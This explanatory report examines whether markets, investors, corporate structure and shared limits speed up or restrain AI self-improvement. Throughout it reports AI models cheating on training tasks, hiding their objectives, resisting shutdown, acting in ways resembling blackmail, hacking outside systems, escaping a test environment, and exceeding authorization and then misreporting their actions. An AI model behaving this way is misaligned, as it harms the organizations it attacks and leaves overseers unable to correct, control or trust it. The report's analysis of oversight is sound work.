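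A narrow acceleration would still bring some profit. Some of the same research makes models cheaper to run, which benefits a lab that spends more than half its revenue on compute even if its models get no smarter. Customers also already buy some of the narrow skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to show up in tasks that a computer can check, such as software development and mathematics, and coding is among the labs' best businesses. A lab's coding revenue could rise for years before the lab learned whether the progress would extend to other tasks. Investors might also pay for the chance that a narrow system would discover something broader, such as a way for AI to learn a new job from a few examples.

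Benchmarks already seem to measure something narrower than useful work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 even the two models that scored highest on its own capabilities index did not do its staff's real tasks to the standard it expects of employees. If this gap between scores and useful work persists, later points on the index may bring in less revenue than earlier ones did, which would weaken the commercial loops.

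### Whether experiments would run short of chips

Erdil and Barnett had to borrow a figure from US manufacturing to judge whether a chip shortage would hold back AI researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily compute and labor replace each other in AI companies.

They gathered 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from various years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies responded to prices. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for people. If the ratio barely changes, companies probably need both.

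The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor depended on how compute was measured. It was 2.58 for computing power itself, which means compute and labor replaced each other easily. When compute was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The results differ so much because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-sized experiment cost more each year even as the price of computing power fell.

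Whether better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion depends on whether large experiments are essential to AI research. If they are, a fixed stock of chips limits the research no matter how many AI researchers a lab runs. An explosion would then happen only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If careful thought can replace large experiments, an explosion remains possible.

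Their data are not enough to settle the question. They had no record of each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI later estimated almost the reverse for OpenAI in 2024, with final training runs taking only about a tenth of research and development compute. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong, especially the second.

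Newer work has not produced a better measurement. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and AI might learn to do this better. Other writers have simply assumed a middle position. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

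labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Making researchers four times as productive then makes progress about 2.1 times as fast. To make it four times as fast, the lab also needs four times the compute.

Even people who know the labs well disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses strong doubt about that figure and estimates that about a fivefold gain would be enough.

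A shortage of compute would make commercial success more important to AI progress. A small startup with clever agents could in principle accelerate without customers if thinking alone were enough, but if every new idea needs an expensive test, only companies that can keep buying chips could keep accelerating. Their progress would be slower than in a software explosion, but outsiders could track it through chip orders and electricity use.

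### How much research AI can do

Tests of AI on research tasks have produced mixed results. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Current systems also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and those that do well on benchmarks do not always make real work more productive.

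Whole research projects are harder. Chan and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat laxer than at the main conference. Trehan and Chopra (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, studied four attempts to have AI do research on its own and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

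Agents do better when the goal is a number they can keep checking, though they run out of ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model that hobbyists and researchers compete to train quickly. Competitors spend about $2,500 of labor on each 1 percent gain in speed. The agent's first gains cost far less, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but if the pattern is general, a lab would make little more progress by letting the same agent search longer and would need a better model to reach the harder ideas.

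Anthropic's figures from its own work are much more impressive. Claude now writes 90 percent of its own code, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026), a French report on the company's prospectus. Infobae, also citing the prospectus, reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic based that estimate on ratings by its own models.

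These figures are compatible with the failures in tests, because a lab can give AI the tasks it does well and leave the rest to people. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research. If AI did that 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no other help, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Lines of code are an even worse measure, since an agent may write ten lines where a person would have written three, or build tools that nobody would have paid a person to build.

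The amount of code merged can still give a rough lower limit on how much coding agents have raised researchers' output. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's earlier report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model that Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Equal quality is a big assumption, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis's assumptions and conclusion.

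### Anthropic's doubled pace

The best evidence on the effect of this help comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

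METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration is harder to check, because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubled pace does not show that the research loop exceeds one. A loop of 0.6 could produce a burst of faster progress when coding agents first became useful, then fade back to a slower pace. A similar acceleration has happened before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Distinguishing a burst from a self-sustaining acceleration would require seeing whether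 the next few models raise the pace again, and by how much.

Some observers expect growth to become self-sustaining. Anthropic told investors it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

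Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but labs also use compute for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a lab has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

If Tadepalli is right, better software alone is further from causing an explosion than METR's estimate suggests. Tadepalli's argument weakens the case for a commercial acceleration much less. Anthropic could afford more experiments partly because customers were buying far more of its AI, and partly because investors expected them to buy even more. Some of the acceleration that Tadepalli attributes to compute may therefore have come from better AI increasing sales, which helped pay for the compute. That part would weaken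 if customers stopped buying.

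## Whether the market restrains dangerous development

Customers might also stop buying if an AI system turned out to be dangerous. Richard Socher, the head of Recursive, thinks this keeps companies in check. Lichtenberg reports that at a conference in December 2026, Socher was optimistic about self-improving AI "because of capitalism". Socher argued that if a company spends billions of dollars on an AI that proves to be fundamentally misaligned, it will turn the AI off.

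The market can restrain dangerous development only if the company sees the fault in its AI, expects to lose more from the fault than the AI earns, and can still turn the AI off. Each of these conditions can fail.

### Faults that nobody notices

Customers notice faults that spoil their own work. If an agent breaks a company's website or runs up a huge bill, its developer will probably lose that company's business. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of three of its Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

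Customers are much less likely to notice a fault that harms somebody else, or one that appears only when nobody is checking. In Socher's story, an AI told to raise a customer satisfaction score might hand out $1,000 gift certificates or run a million bots that give top ratings. The company would quickly notice the certificates because it would be paying for them, but the bots could go unnoticed for much longer because the company would see only a rising score.

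Developers see more than their customers do, but they miss faults too. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat until late in training. It was quicker with Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff saw the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and they discarded three days of training. But human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

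Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said this could make misalignment harder for it to measure.

### Faults that cost the owner too little

A company that cares only about profit should decide whether to turn off a faulty AI by comparing what the AI will earn from now on with what the fault will cost. The billions it has already spent should not affect the decision, because it cannot get them back.

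Suppose a model will earn $6 billion over the next year, and a fault gives it a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion. Its own expected loss is therefore $1 billion, and it makes more money by leaving the model on. The expected loss to everyone is $10 billion, so society would be better off if the company turned the model off.

An insurer could correct this by charging the company for the full risk. But Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

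Even when a fault costs too much to ignore, a company would usually rather repair the model than scrap it. This may be enough if the repair works. But if the repair only trains the model to hide the fault, the company will put the model back on sale with more confidence than before.

### Systems that are hard to turn off

Companies can still turn their models off. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alarm is false. But *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. The company also warned that agents may work too fast for human reviewers to follow.

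There are also more ordinary obstacles to turning off an AI. A company whose AI writes most of its code would have to stop much of its own work to do so. Anthropic told investors that a misaligned model used inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models, and turning off the first model afterward would not remove them.

A company also cannot turn off a model that other people have downloaded, such as Recursive's Flint. This matters little for a small coding model, but it would be a serious problem with a dangerous one.

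### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI lost research time when it paused AI training in August 2026. Its agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, along with four other services that the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Then Astra, an upcoming model, got further in tests than OpenAI expected. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules it first published in 2023. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

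OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. The company described the cost and delay to its research as "great". Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

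Customers seem to have had little influence on this decision, because work on products continued and the danger had appeared in OpenAI's own research, which customers do not see. The law does not seem to have forced it either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the company's framework and quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

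Reputation probably mattered, because it was widely known that OpenAI's agents had broken into other organizations' systems. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable model. Their staff were also pressing them. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours.

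The pause therefore shows that a company will give up some speed after a public failure, but it is weaker evidence about what a company would do if only its own staff knew of the danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the public needs predictable slowdowns it can verify, not ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, after its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. It had already frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, before those incidents. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty and reinstated them only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

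Anthropic had commercial reasons for this, since broken training tasks make worse products and valuable models need protection from theft. The repairs also made its AI less dangerous. To find out how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models behaved much better in the same cybersecurity simulations. Socher's argument fits this case well, because the company's interest in a good product led it to remove a cause of dangerous behavior.

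### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorization and whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

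No regulator ordered the cancellation, and some customers were unhappy about it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The news also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, when the company would have wanted something new to show. OpenAI seems to have acted on its own judgment despite some immediate commercial pressure.

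Cancelling the release may still have been good business. A company that gives an agent access to its files and accounts does not want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. Customers would have discovered some of this behavior, and OpenAI would have lost their trust. The delay was also short. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions, and it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Cancelling a release costs a company much less when a replacement is a few weeks away than when it has nothing else to sell.

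Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, although the AI Security Institute had just reported that the model carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that leaving such decisions to companies is reckless, partly because Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are behind and have strong reasons to release whatever they have.

### Models Anthropic held back

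Anthropic has kept some of its most capable models from the public, but has given up less income than this might suggest. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a technical description of two of its models, the company offered Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations that defend critical software. It sold the same underlying model to everyone else as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar compromise by restricting Astra's most powerful hacking tools, and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate security work.

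Other models stay inside the company. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two models from the company's August report. Anthropic reserved one, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, for internal use, and did not expect to deploy the other widely even among its own staff. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model on sale.

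A company might keep a model internal because it is dangerous, because it costs too much to run or because a better one is coming soon, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. Whatever the reason, the company's own agents can still use the model for research.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies should have to release a model before using it for AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears this would create perverse incentives. For example, a lab that wanted to use a dangerous model in its research would have a reason to release it to the public.

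The law has caused a faster and more complete withdrawal than any of these decisions. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later it had to suspend access to both, regardless of customer demand, to comply with US export controls. It restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026).

A powerful customer can also punish a company for setting limits. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced an order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War named the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. It told investors that the dispute might lead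 other customers to delay purchases or not buy. Anthropic risked income for a principle, though the dispute was about how customers use AI rather than how fast Anthropic develops it.

### Warnings that did not put investors off

Investors could restrain a company by refusing to fund dangerous work. Anthropic's share sale partly tested this, because the company described the danger in its prospectus before selling shares. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages concern risks, most of them ordinary ones such as competition. The passages on human survival are short, as Mowshowitz complained, but they warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, and that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

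Investors ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026). Orders reached nearly $500 billion, although Ingram notes that investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of it. The company priced the shares at $83 each in November, $5 above the top of its planned range. It raised $68 billion from the sale and another $26 billion in a private offering, enough in total to cover its compute and infrastructure bills for more than two years at the third-quarter rate.

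The sale does not prove that investors ignored the danger. The price might have been higher without the danger, since rumors had put Anthropic's valuation closer to $2 trillion and it reached $1.5 trillion. Many buyers had also heard the warnings before. Others may have treated them as a legal formality, or reasoned like the investors in Miller's model, who disregard outcomes in which money becomes worthless. The warnings still did not stop Anthropic from raising all the money it sought.

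Investors may react more strongly to the prospect of AI labs slowing down than to the dangers of AI. In September, Jackson reported signs that investors were responding badly to talk of safety problems, citing a fall in Asian chipmakers' shares. These investors may have feared the AI itself, but chipmakers' shareholders would also have reason to worry if labs slowed down and bought fewer chips.

### What staff and outsiders can reveal

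Investors and customers can respond only to dangers they know about, and they depend on a company's staff and outside evaluators to find them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

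The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders do not have the evidence to decide who is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while trying to do good. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other researchers may now be less willing to tell an evaluator about a problem, and customers and investors would learn of fewer faults as a result.

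Competition gives companies another reason to hide evidence. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the October report to remove information that could help other developers move faster. This precaution is sensible in a race, and perhaps safe, but it left readers without most of the evidence METR had found useful. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

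### What corporate form can do

A public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit without breaching its duty to its stockholders, but Delaware law gives its directors a lot of freedom in balancing the two. Stockholders with a large enough holding can sue if directors fail to balance them, but the public cannot, even though directors are supposed to consider the people the company's conduct affects.

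Anthropic has added protections of its own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that it created five classes of stock and sold only one of them to the public. The prospectus gives the details:

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote a share |
| N | Mainly business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |
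| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1 percent of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

Anthropic describes its financially independent trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. If stockholders demanded faster development, a board with a majority chosen by these trustees could refuse. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks its members look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

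This structure protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient stockholders, but it does not make them cautious. If the founders believe humanity will be safer with Anthropic winning the race, they can use the same votes to go faster. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit duty. Given the high price, most buyers probably did not expect that duty to cost them much.

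No class of stock protects Anthropic from its suppliers or customers. Some of its compute contracts require minimum payments regardless of how much it sells, and Mills notes that missing certain obligations could cause defaults elsewhere. If the board decided to stop developing new models, the company would still owe those payments.

Staff can also defeat the board, because legal control gives a board little power if the scarce researchers and chips the company depends on can go elsewhere. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

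### Limits that apply to everyone

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers, so several developers have proposed slowing down together. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their reasoning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

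Such limits need a measurement. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, so a lower loss means better predictions. Labs often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

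Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he objected to using loss alone as a limit. It leaves out everything that a model gains from reinforcement learning, as some of Kaplan's figures, collected by the Japanese site oaoage, show:

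| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Labs could also alter their loss by changing how they train or test a model. If they could not lower it further, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous because it seems to have made o3 more responsive to its grader.

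Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would be harder to game but would also give rival companies more to argue about. Limiting compute would not be a simple alternative. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

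Socher instead objects that a pause everyone joins mainly helps the leading companies, because it keeps them in the lead. This is true of an equal slowdown. If every lab halves its speed, a lab that is three months behind will need six months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader can charge high prices for longer.

A ceiling would have the opposite effect. Suppose the leader is one month away from the ceiling and its rival is four months away. The leader has to stop after a month, and the rival catches up three months later. Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to a ceiling, so Socher's objection applies less to it. A leader could still benefit if it helped write the limits or had more money to spend on proving its safeguards. Socher has an interest here too, since Recursive is behind the leading labs and its whole business is self-improving AI.

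He also argued that other countries would not slow down until they were ahead, and that a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. That argument may be too pessimistic about a limit that applied only to the few companies able to buy enormous numbers of chips. It is harder to rebut if small companies can make important advances with little compute.

Anthropic wants a lawful way for the industry to slow down together that outsiders can verify. Competition law is an obstacle because it restricts what rival companies may agree about their products. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. If every lab takes this position, none will slow down until a government or an enforceable agreement makes them all do so.

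On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A court order against all five companies would remove each one's fear of losing customers to the other four. It would not stop Chinese developers, or a startup like Recursive that the groups have not sued. The case also gives companies a reason to say less about the dangers of their work. Anthropic's warnings help protect it from investors who might later claim it misled them, but the same warnings could help the groups that want to stop it from building its next model.
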